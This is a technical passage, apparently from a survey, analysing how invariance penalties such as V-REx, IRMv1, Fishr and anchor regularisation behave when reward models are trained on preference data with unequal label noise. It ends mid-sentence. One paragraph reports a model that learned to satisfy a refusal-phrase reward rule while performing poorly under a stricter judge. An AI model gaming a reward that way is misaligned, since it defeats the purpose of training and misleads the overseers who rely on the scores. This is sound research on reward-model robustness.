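Suppose one response in each pair is truly better, and source e records the other one as preferred with probability ε_e, whatever the pair. From here on, let m be the margin in the correct direction: the reward of the better response minus that of the worse one. A correct label then has a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), and a flipped label has a loss of

log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + m.

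Every flip therefore adds exactly m to the loss. Averaging over correct and flipped labels gives

R_e = E[log(1 + e^(−m))] + ε_e E[m].

Pan and colleagues similarly split the risk for any loss into a part measured against true labels and a part measured against wrong ones. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the two parts differ only by the margin.

If all margins in a source equal s, the risk is lowest at s = log((1 − ε)/ε), where the model gives the better response a 1 − ε chance of winning. The risk there is the noise floor:

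−ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.05 in source A and 0.25 in source B, the noise floors are 0.199 and 0.562. No reward model can bring B's risk down to A's floor without memorising labels.

Now let the sources share the same pairs, so that they differ only in their flips. The first term of R_e is then the same everywhere, and the V-REx penalty is

V = Var(ε) (E[m])²,

where Var(ε) is the variance of the flip rates across sources. No spurious feature appears in this formula. The penalty grows with the average correct margin, so V-REx rewards a model for being less sure of correct rankings.

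For IRMv1, the derivative with respect to the reward scale is G_e = ε_e E[m] − E[m σ(−m)]. Squaring it and averaging over sources gives

Var(ε) (E[m])² + (ε̄ E[m] − E[m σ(−m)])²,

where ε̄ is the mean flip rate. The first term is the V-REx penalty. The second is zero when the reward scale suits the pooled labels. So when sources share their pairs and labels flip at random, the IRMv1 penalty is never smaller than the V-REx penalty. If every margin equals s, it simplifies to

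s² [Var(ε) + (ε̄ − σ(−s))²].

### How far the margins shrink

In the example, the mean flip rate is 0.15 and the variance is 0.01. Pooled training chooses s = log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, with risks of 0.249 in A and 0.596 in B. The V-REx objective is

J = log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.15s + 0.01λs²,

and it is lowest where σ(−s) = 0.15 + 0.02λs. The table shows the solutions, along with the local minima of J under IRMv1.

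| λ | V-REx: margin | V-REx: predicted chance that the better response wins | IRMv1: margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 82% | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 69% | 0.17 or 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 54% | 0.01 or 1.31 |

The shrinkage comes from how V-REx weights the two sources. At λ = 10, source A has a weight of −0.6 and source B a weight of 2.6, so the weighted flip rate is (−0.6 × 0.05 + 2.6 × 0.25)/2 = 0.31. V-REx therefore trains the model as if 31% of labels were wrong, although the rate is only 5% in source A and 25% in source B. The extrapolation was meant to represent a new dataset with a weaker shortcut, but here it represents one with worse labellers.

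IRMv1 has two local minima whenever λ is above about 6.4. At λ = 10, they are at margins of 0.17, where J is 0.667, and 1.40, where J is 0.671, and J peaks at 0.720 between them. Training that starts from a margin of zero stops at 0.17, where the model gives the better response a 54% chance. Training that reaches 1.73 before the penalty applies falls back only to 1.40, an 80% chance. The larger-margin minimum stays at or above 1.29 however large λ is, so after a warm-up IRMv1 can preserve more of the margin than V-REx does. But once λ exceeds about 9.8, the smaller-margin minimum has the lower J, so the margin that minimizes J drops suddenly, as Wang and colleagues predict for IRMv1.

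If all margins shrink by the same factor, the ranking of responses stays the same. The smaller rewards still matter in RLHF, where developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original language model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty. Developers could correct uniform shrinkage by rescaling the rewards. The damage is harder to repair if the margins shrink only in some sources, or if the reward model relies on other features instead of quality.

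The first of these can happen when a reward model can identify a prompt's source, for instance from its topic or style, and sets a separate margin for each source. Under V-REx at λ = 10, training that starts from margins near zero ends with a margin of 1.10 in B and 0.62 in A. The best values for their labels are 1.10 and 2.94. The model then gives the better response a 75% chance of being preferred in B, the noisy source, and a 65% chance in A, the clean one, although A's labels are right 95% of the time.

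IRMv1 allows the two sources to have different margins. Its penalty is zero at a margin of 2.94 in A and 1.10 in B, and the mean risk is also lowest there, so training can reach these margins if it gets past the barriers near zero. The reward scale then depends on which source a prompt resembles.

### Fishr and the size of features

Suppose a quality feature is higher by δ in the better response of every pair, and every margin is s. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature's weight in the reward head is −σ(−s)δ for a correct label and σ(s)δ for a flipped one. Since σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, these two values are always δ apart, and their variance is

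ε(1 − ε)δ².

The Fishr penalty no longer depends on the margin. Changing the head's weight shifts both gradients by the same amount, which doesn't change their variance, so the penalty doesn't constrain the weight, and even the null reward has the same penalty as the best one.

In the example, the variances are 0.0475δ² in A and 0.1875δ² in B, and the Fishr penalty is 0.0049δ⁴. Training can lower the penalty only by shrinking the feature, and a larger head weight can then restore the margin, as in the section on Fishr. Weight decay limits how much the head weight can grow to compensate. The penalty here favors shrinking the quality feature, even though quality predicts the better response perfectly in both sources.

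If Fishr does not subtract the squared average gradient, its penalty is Var(ε)(2σ(s) − 1)²δ⁴, which is zero for the null reward and grows with the margin. At λ = 10 and δ = 1, this penalty reduces the best margin from 1.73 to 1.46. With unequal noise, this version therefore affects both the features and the margins, while the version that subtracts the squared average gradient affects only the features.

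### When the penalties prefer length

Unequal noise can make a useful feature look less stable than a shortcut. With the same flip rates of 5% and 25%, quality agrees with 95% of the recorded labels in source A and 75% in source B. In this example, the longer response wins 70% of recorded comparisons in both sources. The table compares the best pooled reward that uses quality alone with the best that uses length alone. The Fishr values assume a feature difference of 1.

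| Reward model | Bonus | Risk in A | Risk in B | Mean risk | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty | Fishr penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.73 | 0.249 | 0.596 | 0.423 | 0.0301 | 0.0301 | 0.0049 |
| Length only | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three penalties are lower for the length-only representation, but its mean risk is much higher, so the quality representation still has the lower total loss when λ is small. With V-REx, the length-only representation has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 25, even if the quality bonus takes its best value for each λ. The threshold is about 7.5 for IRMv1. For Fishr, it is about 38 if the features are fixed, and higher if the network can shrink them.

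The problem is more serious when the reward model has access to both features. If the flips are random and length matches 70% of the recorded labels in both sources, the better response must be the longer one in 72% of pairs in A and 90% in B. Given which response is better, length provides no further information about the label within either source. The next table gives the reward that minimises J under V-REx.

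| λ | Quality bonus | Length bonus | Margin when the better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | −0.26 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.79 | −0.73 |

Pooled training ranks the better response first in every pair. It gives length a small negative bonus, because a pair whose better response is shorter probably comes from A, where labels are more reliable. V-REx reverses the sign of this bonus at λ ≈ 4.6. Above λ ≈ 14, the model always ranks the longer response first, which is right in 72% of pairs in A and 90% in B.

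As λ grows, the solution approaches the length-only reward. V-REx discards whichever feature has the less stable relation to the recorded labels. In the previous section's example that feature was length, but here the difference in label noise makes it quality. IRMv1 also fails to preserve quality at large λ, because only the null reward and the length-only reward have a penalty of exactly zero.

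### Experiments on domains with unequal noise

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its method may force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere, even where some examples are less noisy. It also says that IRM has an advantage when some domains are intrinsically harder than others.

The paper tested this on linear prediction tasks that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed. In the simplest, an input X₁ causes the outcome Y, which in turn causes a second input X₂:

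Y = aX₁ + N_Y, X₂ = bY + N₂.

N_Y and N₂ are independent noise terms, and a and b are constants. A model predicts Y as αX₁ + βX₂, and its expected squared error is

(α + a(βb − 1))² σ₁² + (βb − 1)² σ_Y² + β² σ₂²,

where σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of X₁, N_Y and N₂. If only σ₂² differs between domains, the error stays equal only when β = 0. Minimising the risk then gives α = a, the causal model. If only σ_Y² differs, the error stays equal only when β = 1/b, and minimising the risk gives α = 0. The model now ignores the cause and reads the outcome from its effect. X₂ contains the noise in Y along with the signal, so a model that relies on X₂ reproduces that noise and has the same error however large it is.

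The experimental results agree with the derivation. The metric is the squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven trials. The results below are for the variant with no hidden variables and no mixing of the inputs.

| What varies between domains | Method | Error on causal weights | Error on non-causal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noise in the effects | REx | 0.001 | 0.008 |
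| Noise in the outcome | IRM | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Noise in the outcome | REx | 0.039 | 19.2 |

Subtracting each domain's outcome variance from its risk did not solve the problem, and it made REx worse in the cases where REx had worked.

Some preference data also contains features caused by the label. In RLCD, the prompts fix the label before a language model writes the responses, so the label affects the style of the responses. If a merged dataset includes such a source, a reward model trained with V-REx can rely on a feature similar to X₂.

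IRM's advantage in these tasks transfers less easily to random flips, because flips change the best reward scale (see the section on IRMv1). IRMv1 therefore also penalises the quality-only reward. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* says it is not overly restrictive to assume that the outcome arises in the same way in every domain, but merged preference datasets with different labellers violate this assumption.

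In the paper's simulated control tasks, REx outperformed both IRM and pooled training, even though randomness in the environment and in the agent's own behaviour made some situations noisier than others. The paper suggests that REx's robustness to changes in the inputs outweighed the noise. With language models, the outcome was closer to that of the linear tasks. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that V-REx can lower performance on prompts with reliable feedback to match performance on prompts with unreliable feedback.

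### Noise that depends on the pair

The identities above assume that every pair in a source has the same chance of a flip. Pan and colleagues argue that noise in preference data usually depends on the example, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If the flip rate is ε_e(x) for pair x, the risk becomes

R_e = E[log(1 + e^(−m))] + ε̄_e E[m] + Cov_e(ε, m),

where ε̄_e is the source's average flip rate and the last term is the covariance between flip rate and margin within the source. When labellers err mostly on close pairs, the covariance is negative and flips cost less. Suppose half the pairs have a margin of 0.5 and half a margin of 2.5. Flipping 25% of all labels at random adds 0.375 to the risk. Flipping 45% of the close pairs and 5% of the clear ones also gives an average flip rate of 25% but adds only 0.175. Two sources with the same flip rate can therefore have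 different risks, and a developer who knows only the average flip rate cannot predict the V-REx penalty.

Random flips at a rate below 50% don't change the sign of the best margin, so pooled training still ranks pairs correctly with enough data. Noise that depends on a feature, however, can reverse the ranking. Qiao and Low also study random flips, using a single rate for all environments.

For example, suppose the better response is longer in 60% of pairs, and both sources contain the same pairs. Source A flips 5% of labels at random. Labellers in source B never err when the better response is longer, but they choose the longer response in 62.5% of pairs where it is worse. B's overall flip rate is again 25%. A reward model trained on B alone would learn a margin of −0.51 when the better response is shorter, and so rank those pairs wrongly. Pooling the sources raises this margin to 0.67,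 because A's labels outweigh B's bias.

The difference between A and B is now the length bias itself, which an invariance penalty should ideally remove. V-REx moves the reward the wrong way. If m₁ is the margin when the better response is longer and m₂ the margin when it is shorter, the gap in risk is

R_B − R_A = 0.23m₂ − 0.03m₁.

At the pooled solution this gap is positive, and lowering m₂ closes it. At λ = 10, m₂ falls from 0.67 to 0.54 while m₁ rises from 3.66 to 3.78, so the length bonus grows from 1.49 to 1.62. V-REx gives the biased source's labels more weight because that source has the higher risk.

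## Can the penalties be corrected for unequal noise?

V-REx and IRMv1 also fail under unequal noise outside preference learning. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) added different amounts of random noise to the inputs of the two training environments in the two-feature model of Colored MNIST. At very large penalty weights, both methods produced a model that always predicts zero. The paper's method, ICorr, penalises differences between environments in the correlation of the model's output with the label, and it recovered the invariant predictor.

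ICorr works because input noise is independent of the label, which is not true of label flips. For preference data, the correlation in ICorr becomes the average recorded margin. Random flips reduce this average to (1 − 2ε_e)E[m], where m is the margin in the correct direction. If the sources share their pairs, the ICorr penalty is 4 Var(ε)(E[m])², four times the V-REx penalty.

Correcting the penalties for preference data therefore requires information about each source's labels. The examples below reuse sources A and B, which contain the same pairs and have flip rates of 0.05 and 0.25. Pooled training gives the better response a margin of 1.73 in every pair, and at that margin the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are both 0.0301.

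### A loss corrected for flips

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, changed the loss so that random flips cancel on average. Let m′ be the margin of the response recorded as preferred, which is m for a correct label and −m for a flipped one. With one flip rate per source, the corrected loss is

ℓ̂(m′) = [(1 − ε_e) ℓ(m′) − ε_e ℓ(−m′)] / (1 − 2ε_e).

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(−m′) = ℓ(m′) + m′, so this simplifies to

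ℓ̂(m′) = ℓ(m′) − κ_e m′, with κ_e = ε_e / (1 − 2ε_e).

The correction subtracts a multiple of the recorded margin from the loss: 0.056 times the margin in source A and 0.5 times in source B. Averaged over label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and shows that it extends to Bradley–Terry reward models.

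After correction, a source's risk is E[log(1 + e^(−m))], whatever its flip rate. If the sources share their pairs, every reward model therefore has a V-REx penalty of zero. The correction also helps in the previous section's example, where V-REx favoured length over quality. Quality matches the true label in every pair from both sources, while length matches it in 72% of pairs in A and 90% in B, so V-REx now penalises length instead of quality.

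For IRMv1, the correction removes the part of the penalty that comes from differences in flip rates. Suppose labellers' true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 1, and some labels are then flipped. The correction changes the best margin from 0.89 in A and 0.47 in B to 1 in both, and the true reward has a penalty of zero. But if the better response would always win without flips, the corrected risk keeps falling as the margin grows. The IRMv1 penalty is then the same as for a source with clean labels, including the barrier that can trap training near the null reward.

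Fishr becomes worse. If a feature is higher by δ in the better response, a correct and a flipped label produce gradients that differ by δ/(1 − 2ε), compared with δ before the correction. The gradient variance rises from ε(1 − ε)δ² to

ε(1 − ε)δ² / (1 − 2ε)².

For δ = 1, the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.059 in A and from 0.1875 to 0.75 in B, and the Fishr penalty rises from 0.0049 to 0.119. A developer who knows the flip rates could remove this effect by subtracting from each entry of a source's variance vector ε_e(1 − ε_e)/(1 − 2ε_e)² times the source's mean squared feature difference. In expectation, this leaves the variance that clean labels would give.

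Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that training with the correction also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples as training with clean labels, which is 1.2 times for A and 4 times for B. Noisier losses also make small batches less reliable for V-REx. With 64 pairs from each source and margins of 1.73, the random flips alone would produce an average V-REx penalty of 0.0095.

Memorisation is another risk, because the corrected loss falls without limit as m′ grows, whereas the ordinary loss cannot fall below zero. A model that can fit every recorded label separately can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by increasing its margins, even on flipped pairs. Natarajan and colleagues prove their result for bounded losses, and Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded model outputs. A large reward model would need a limit on its margins or early stopping.

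Label smoothing, a more common response to noisy labels, has the opposite effect to the correction. Its loss, ℓ(m′) + ε_e m′, adds a multiple of the margin instead of subtracting one. If ε_e is each source's own flip rate, the source risk becomes E[log(1 + e^(−m))] + 2ε_e(1 − ε_e)E[m]. The gap in risk between A and B then grows from 0.2 to 0.28 times the average margin, which nearly doubles the V-REx penalty.

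Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two losses on a task where a language model completes film reviews with positive sentiment. They flipped 40% of the preference labels, trained a reward model, and then trained the language model with reinforcement learning. A separate sentiment classifier scored the results. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss. Training on clean labels gave 0.99. This supports the correction on one dataset with a known flip rate, but the experiment did not include an invariance penalty.

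### Errors in the flip rate

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates a bottleneck. Earlier methods either assumed these rates or estimated them using extra assumptions, clean labels or repeated noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the flip rate by testing values from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on HH-RLHF, and it flagged 39% of samples. The two figures measure different things, but they leave the flip rate very uncertain.

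Experts could relabel a random sample from each source to estimate its flip rate. If the experts are always right, 300 pairs from B would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Let ε̂ be the assumed rate and ε the true one. The corrected risk is then

E[log(1 + e^(−m))] + ((ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂)) E[m].

If the developer has the right flip rate for A but assumes 0.20 for B instead of the true 0.25, the V-REx penalty at a margin of 1.73 is 0.005. If the developer assumes 0.30 for B, the penalty is 0.012. Both are well below the uncorrected 0.0301, but overestimating the rate is more dangerous because it makes the coefficient of E[m] negative. If the better response would always win in the absence of flips, training then rewards larger margins without limit.

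A single flip rate per source also assumes that errors do not depend on the responses. Natarajan and colleagues allow separate rates for the two classes, which could correct for labellers who favour the response on the left if the dataset records the order in which the responses were shown. But *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that such corrections do not cover noise that depends on the individual example.

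In the previous section's example of such noise, labellers in source B err only when the better response is shorter. Correcting each source with its average flip rate makes pooled training worse. The margin falls from 0.67 to 0.51 when the better response is shorter, and grows without limit when it is longer.

V-REx, however, improves. If m₁ is the margin when the better response is longer and m₂ the margin when it is shorter, the gap in corrected risk is

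R_B − R_A = −0.3(m₁ − m₂).

This is proportional to the length bonus, which is half of m₁ − m₂. At λ = 10, both margins keep growing, but the length bonus settles at 0.17, compared with 1.62 when V-REx uses uncorrected losses. The correction removes the average effect of flips but leaves the difference between the sources that comes from length bias.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Another correction keeps the loss unchanged and compares how far each source's risk is above its noise floor. If source e has risk R_e and noise floor H_e, the V-REx penalty becomes the variance of the excess risks R_e − H_e.

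In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) made the same change to methods that minimise the worst risk, such as GroupDRO. In their example, one source always produces the value 0.1, while the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both. Under squared error, 0.6 has the lower worst risk, 0.26 against 0.29, because the noisy source has the higher risk under either prediction. Compared with the better of the two predictions for each source, 0.3 is at most 0.03 worse, while 0.6 is up to 0.21 worse. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) likewise warns that one very noisy source can dominate the maximum, so that the others have little effect on training.

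For logarithmic losses, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) equates the floor with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the relevant features are known. If labels are flipped at random and the preference is otherwise certain, this gives the floors from the previous section, 0.199 for A and 0.562 for B. At the pooled optimum, the excess risks are 0.051 for A and 0.034 for B. Their variance is about 0.00007, compared with 0.0301 for the raw risks.

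If every pair has margin s, the new penalty is 0.01(s − 1.82)². As λ grows, the margin therefore rises from 1.73 to 1.82 instead of shrinking to zero. The null reward now has a penalty of 0.033, because its risk, though equal in both sources, is much further above A's floor than above the other source's.

The correction does nothing for IRMv1 or Fishr, because subtracting a constant from a risk does not change its gradient.

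It also depends on the difference between the floors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in one floor moves the target margin of 1.82 by 0.5. If the flip rates differed by only 0.02, the same error would move it by 5. A floor calculated from a flip rate can easily be wrong by 0.1. Assuming 10% flips in A instead of 5% raises its floor from 0.199 to 0.325. Pairs of nearly equal quality also raise the true floor, even if nobody makes a mistake.

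Agarwal and Zhang estimate each floor by fitting a separate model to each distribution. For reward models, this can remove the signal that V-REx needs. In the earlier quality-and-length example, where labels are equally noisy in both sources, a model trained only on source A would use length and reach a risk of 0.277, and one trained only on source B would reach 0.415. The next table shows the effect of using these risks as floors.

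| Reward model | V-REx penalty, raw risks | V-REx penalty, separately trained floors |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0 | 0.0048 |
| Quality and length (pooled training) | 0.0047 | Less than 0.000001 |

The corrected penalty is now lower for the reward model that uses length. The correction treats length as a legitimate way to lower the risk because the separately trained models use it, so a reward model that ignores length appears to underfit A more than B.

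Estimating floors from annotator agreement avoids this problem, but a length bias shared by all annotators also raises their agreement. Agarwal and Zhang give a related warning that their method can choose a worse compromise if the lowest-risk models differ greatly between distributions, possibly because of overfitting.

### A separate reward scale for each source

Noisier labels also make smaller margins optimal. A developer can allow for this by giving each source a multiplier w_e and replacing its risk with

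R_e = E_e[log(1 + e^(−w_e m′))].

One multiplier must stay fixed, because doubling all of them and halving the rewards leaves the scaled margins unchanged. With B's multiplier set to 1, A's best multiplier is 2.68. The shared margin is then 1.10, which scales to 1.10 for B and 2.94 for A, so both sources reach their noise floors and the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

This correction needs no flip rates, because training can fit the multipliers to the labels. But fitting them makes the IRMv1 penalty useless, because rescaling the rewards can't then improve the fit any further. In the quality-and-length example, even a reward that uses only length would incur no IRMv1 penalty, although its effective length bonus would be 2.20 in A and 1.39 in B.

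The test is still somewhat informative if the multipliers come from outside information, such as annotator agreement. The full IRM condition is also still somewhat informative, because one multiplier per source cannot change the relative weights of quality and length.

A multiplier suits data from labellers who are less reliable on close pairs but still almost always right on clear ones. Random flips affect clear pairs just as much as close ones. If true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and a quarter of labels are then flipped, the best multiplier is 0.47 for pairs with a true margin of 1 and 0.33 for pairs with a true margin of 3. A source containing both kinds of pair therefore has no single correct multiplier.

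The next table compares the penalties for the quality reward in A and B. The margin is 1.73, except under separate scales, where the shared margin is 1.10. The Fishr column assumes δ = 1.

| Correction | V-REx | IRMv1 | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0301 | 0.0301 | 0.0049 |
| Flip-corrected loss | 0 | 0.0677 | 0.119 |
| Noise floor subtracted | 0.00007 | 0.0301 | 0.0049 |
| Separate reward scales | 0.0331 | 0 | 0.0059 |

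The IRMv1 penalty under the flip-corrected loss is high because a margin of 1.73 is too small for clean labels. The penalty is the same in both sources and approaches zero as the margin grows. With separate scales, the risks are still unequal, so V-REx still penalises the reward.

### Anchoring to a trusted source

To stop V-REx from making the model worse on its best source, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). Its penalty compares each less reliable context c with a trusted anchor:

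Σ (R_c − sg[R_anchor])², summed over all contexts except the anchor.

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the anchor's risk as a constant when training computes gradients. The penalty therefore has no gradient that directly raises the anchor's risk. With two sources and the penalty averaged over both, as in J, the anchor's gradient always has a weight of 1, and the other source has a weight of

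1 + 2λ(R_c − R_anchor).

Wang and colleagues prove that the V-REx objective can fall while the anchor gets worse once λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap in risk. At the pooled optimum of sources A and B, this happens above λ ≈ 2.9. They add that AIR removes only the direct pressure on the anchor, because the contexts share parameters and an update for another context can still affect it.

The experiments trained a language model, Qwen-2.5-14B, instead of a reward model, on tasks in safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. Each task came in several forms. The anchor forms were questions that a program could check, such as multiple-choice items. The open variants included jailbreak prompts and moral dilemmas. A frozen copy of the same model judged most of the open variants during training.

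Training ran for 3,000 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues also tested GSPO, a related method. GPT-4.1 scored the open answers in the final evaluation. Group accuracy is the share of tasks for which the model answered every variant correctly.

| Method | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics | Safety, new prompts | Moral reasoning, new prompts | Mathematics, new prompts |
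|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15% | 34.31% | 64.60% | 13.73% | 14.71% | 40.71% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40% | 7.15% | 60.71% | 8.82% | 3.68% | 42.48% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.62% | 59.85% | 63.72% | 60.78% | 47.79% | 61.06% |
| GSPO | 70.19% | 40.15% | 65.49% | 16.67% | 19.12% | 54.87% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 33.20% | 10.80% | 58.94% | 12.75% | 11.76% | 45.13% |
| GSPO with AIR | 98.08% | 65.69% | 68.14% | 63.73% | 49.26% | 51.33% |

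The new prompts came from different generation models and procedures. AIR improved safety and moral reasoning in every comparison, but its effect on mathematics was mixed. V-REx did little harm in mathematics with GRPO. Wang and colleagues say this is because most mathematics answers are easy to verify, so the contexts differ less in reliability.

In another test, a rule that rewarded refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" replaced the judge for open answers. The model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to satisfy the rule but did poorly under a stricter judge. The model trained with AIR also satisfied the rule but remained safe, because the anchors still had reliable feedback.

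The comparison with V-REx is less conclusive than it appears in the table. Wang and colleagues tested a range of penalty weights for AIR and chose 0.0008, but they don't report a weight or a search for V-REx. A poorly chosen weight could explain part of its decline. The V-REx figures on familiar prompts may also have been calculated differently. Every other group accuracy in those three columns matches a whole number of tasks, out of 104, 137 and 113 respectively, but none of the six V-REx figures does.

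### Anchoring a pairwise loss

The risk in these experiments is the negative of the average reward that the language model earns for its own answers. A good enough model could earn full reward on the open prompts as well as on the anchors, so the anchor sets a target that the other contexts can reach.

A pairwise loss does not have this property when label noise differs. If source A is the anchor, AIR pulls B's risk towards A's, which can be as low as 0.199. But B's noise floor is 0.562, so the reward model can close the gap only by memorising wrong labels. This is an inference from the formulas, since Wang and colleagues did not test a pairwise loss. If both sources are at their floors and λ = 10, B's labels, a quarter of which are wrong, have a weight of 8.3. To bring B's risk down to A's floor, the model would have to memorise nearly four fifths of B's wrong labels, assuming that memorised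 pairs have almost no loss and the remaining pairs share one margin.

If the model cannot memorise, anchoring does less damage than V-REx. When the model gives every pair the same margin, anchoring lowers that margin from 1.73 to 1.26 at λ = 10, while V-REx lowers it to 0.80. Under anchoring, the margin never falls below 1.10, the best value for B alone. Anchoring the excess risks or the flip-corrected risks would remove the unreachable target, but the developer would again need noise floors or flip rates.

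A trusted source can also be a poor anchor because its pairs are hard. In the earlier example, labels in sources C and D follow the same preferences, but C contains close pairs and D clear ones. The true reward model's risk is 0.39 lower in D than in C. With C as the anchor and λ = 10, D's gradient has a weight of −6.8, so training makes the model worse on the clear pairs. The anchor must therefore have reliable labels and pairs that match the other sources in difficulty.

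Anchoring does not carry over well to IRMv1 or Fishr. IRMv1 compares each source's derivative with zero, so it has no shared target for an anchor to replace. Fishr could compare B's gradient variance with a fixed copy of A's, but in the example this would shrink the quality feature about 2.7 times as fast as ordinary Fishr at the same λ.

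## What happens when one dataset is much larger than another?

Public preference datasets differ widely in size. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 response pairs, HelpSteer3-Preference about 40,000, HH-RLHF about 170,000 and SHP about 385,000. When a developer merges such datasets, their sizes affect how much each pair counts, how precisely a training batch measures each dataset, and how often training repeats the smaller datasets. The examples below use a large dataset of 100,000 pairs and a small one of 2,000.

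### How much each pair counts

The objective J gives both sources the same weight, so each pair in the small source counts 50 times as much as a pair in the large one. Weighting the sources by size instead gives every pair equal weight, but leaves the small source with only 2% of the total.

Weighting the two sources equally makes the mean risk less precise. If losses have the same variance in both sources, the unweighted mean of the two risks is only as precise as an average over about 7,800 pairs, although the data contain 102,000.

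The penalties can also use size weights. If the sources have shares p and 1 − p, the variance of their risks is

V = p(1 − p)(R_1 − R_2)².

Switching from equal weights to weights based on dataset size lowers the factor p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.019, so the same gap in risk gives a V-REx penalty 13 times smaller. The Fishr penalty shrinks by the same factor. In IRMv1, the smaller dataset's squared derivative gets a weight of 2% instead of 50%.

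Xie and colleagues define pooled training as weighting datasets by size and V-REx as weighting them equally. When dataset sizes differ, the two methods therefore differ in weighting as well as in the penalty, and either could explain an improvement.

In the quality-and-length example, suppose the large dataset is source A, where the longer response wins 90% of pairs, and the small one is source B, where it wins 80%. The quality bonus is 1.10 in every case below.

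| Weights in mean risk | Weights in V-REx penalty | Length bonus at λ = 0 | Length bonus at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| By size | By size | 2.18 | 1.71 |
| By size | Equal | 2.18 | 0.64 |

With size weights in both the mean risk and the penalty, a penalty weight of 100 reduces the length bonus to about the level that equal weighting reaches with no penalty. The third row shows that the weights in the penalty matter more here than those in the mean risk. A developer can therefore count every pair equally in the mean risk and still give each source equal weight in the penalty.

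### Sampling error in the V-REx penalty

When the penalty weights datasets equally, sampling error in a small dataset has as much influence as sampling error in a large one. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRM is defined on the population loss, while IRMv1 uses the average loss over a training sample. V-REx and Fishr also use a sample in place of the population, and in practice each training step uses only a small batch.

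Suppose a batch contains b_e pairs from source e, and the loss has standard deviation σ_e within that source. The measured risk then has a sampling variance of σ_e²/b_e. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that the V-REx penalty is proportional to the average squared difference between pairs of risks. Sampling error adds the variances of both risks to each expected squared difference, whether or not the true risks differ. Averaging over all pairs of sources gives

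E[V̂] = V + ((K − 1)/K²) Σ_e σ_e²/b_e,

where V̂ is the penalty measured on the batch and K is the number of sources.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) derives the equivalent result for differences in a model's performance between social groups. It warns that the upward bias can lead developers to correct disparities that do not exist, which may make the model worse for everyone.

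If a batch has 64 pairs from two sources and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5, the bias in the V-REx penalty is 0.004 when each source supplies 32 pairs and 0.063 when one supplies 63 and the other 1. For comparison, the pooled model in the quality-and-length example has a true penalty of 0.0047.

Random batches from the merged data are close to the second case, since they contain 1.25 pairs from the small source on average. About 28% of batches contain none, which leaves the small source's risk undefined, and another 36% contain exactly one.

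The bias also changes what the model learns, because σ_e depends on the margins. Suppose both sources have a flip rate of 15% and the better response has the same margin s in every pair. The loss on a flipped label is then s higher than on a correct one, so the loss variance is 0.1275s², and shrinking the margins reduces the bias. The true V-REx penalty is zero for every s, so it would leave s at 1.73, the value from pooled training. At λ = 10, sampling error lowers s to 1.36 with a 32/32 split and to 0.39 with a 63/1 split. The reward model then gives the better response an 80% chance of winning with the first split and 60% with the second, instead of the correct 85%. Sampling error therefore moves training towards the null reward, which has the same loss on every pair.

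### Sampling error in IRMv1 and Fishr

IRMv1 squares the average derivative G_e of each source. If the derivatives of single pairs, −mσ(−m), have variance τ_e² within the source, the expected penalty is

E[Ĝ_e²] = G_e² + τ_e²/b_e.

The bias averaged over sources is (1/K) Σ τ_e²/b_e. The factor (K − 1)/K from V-REx is missing because IRMv1 compares each derivative with zero, not with a mean estimated from the same batch. In the example with equal margins, the derivatives for a correct and a flipped label differ by s, as their losses do, so the IRMv1 bias is twice the V-REx bias.

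Fishr needs at least two pairs from each source. Ramé and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by n_e − 1, which gives 0/0 for a single pair. With two or more, each entry of the variance vector is unbiased, but its sampling variance is

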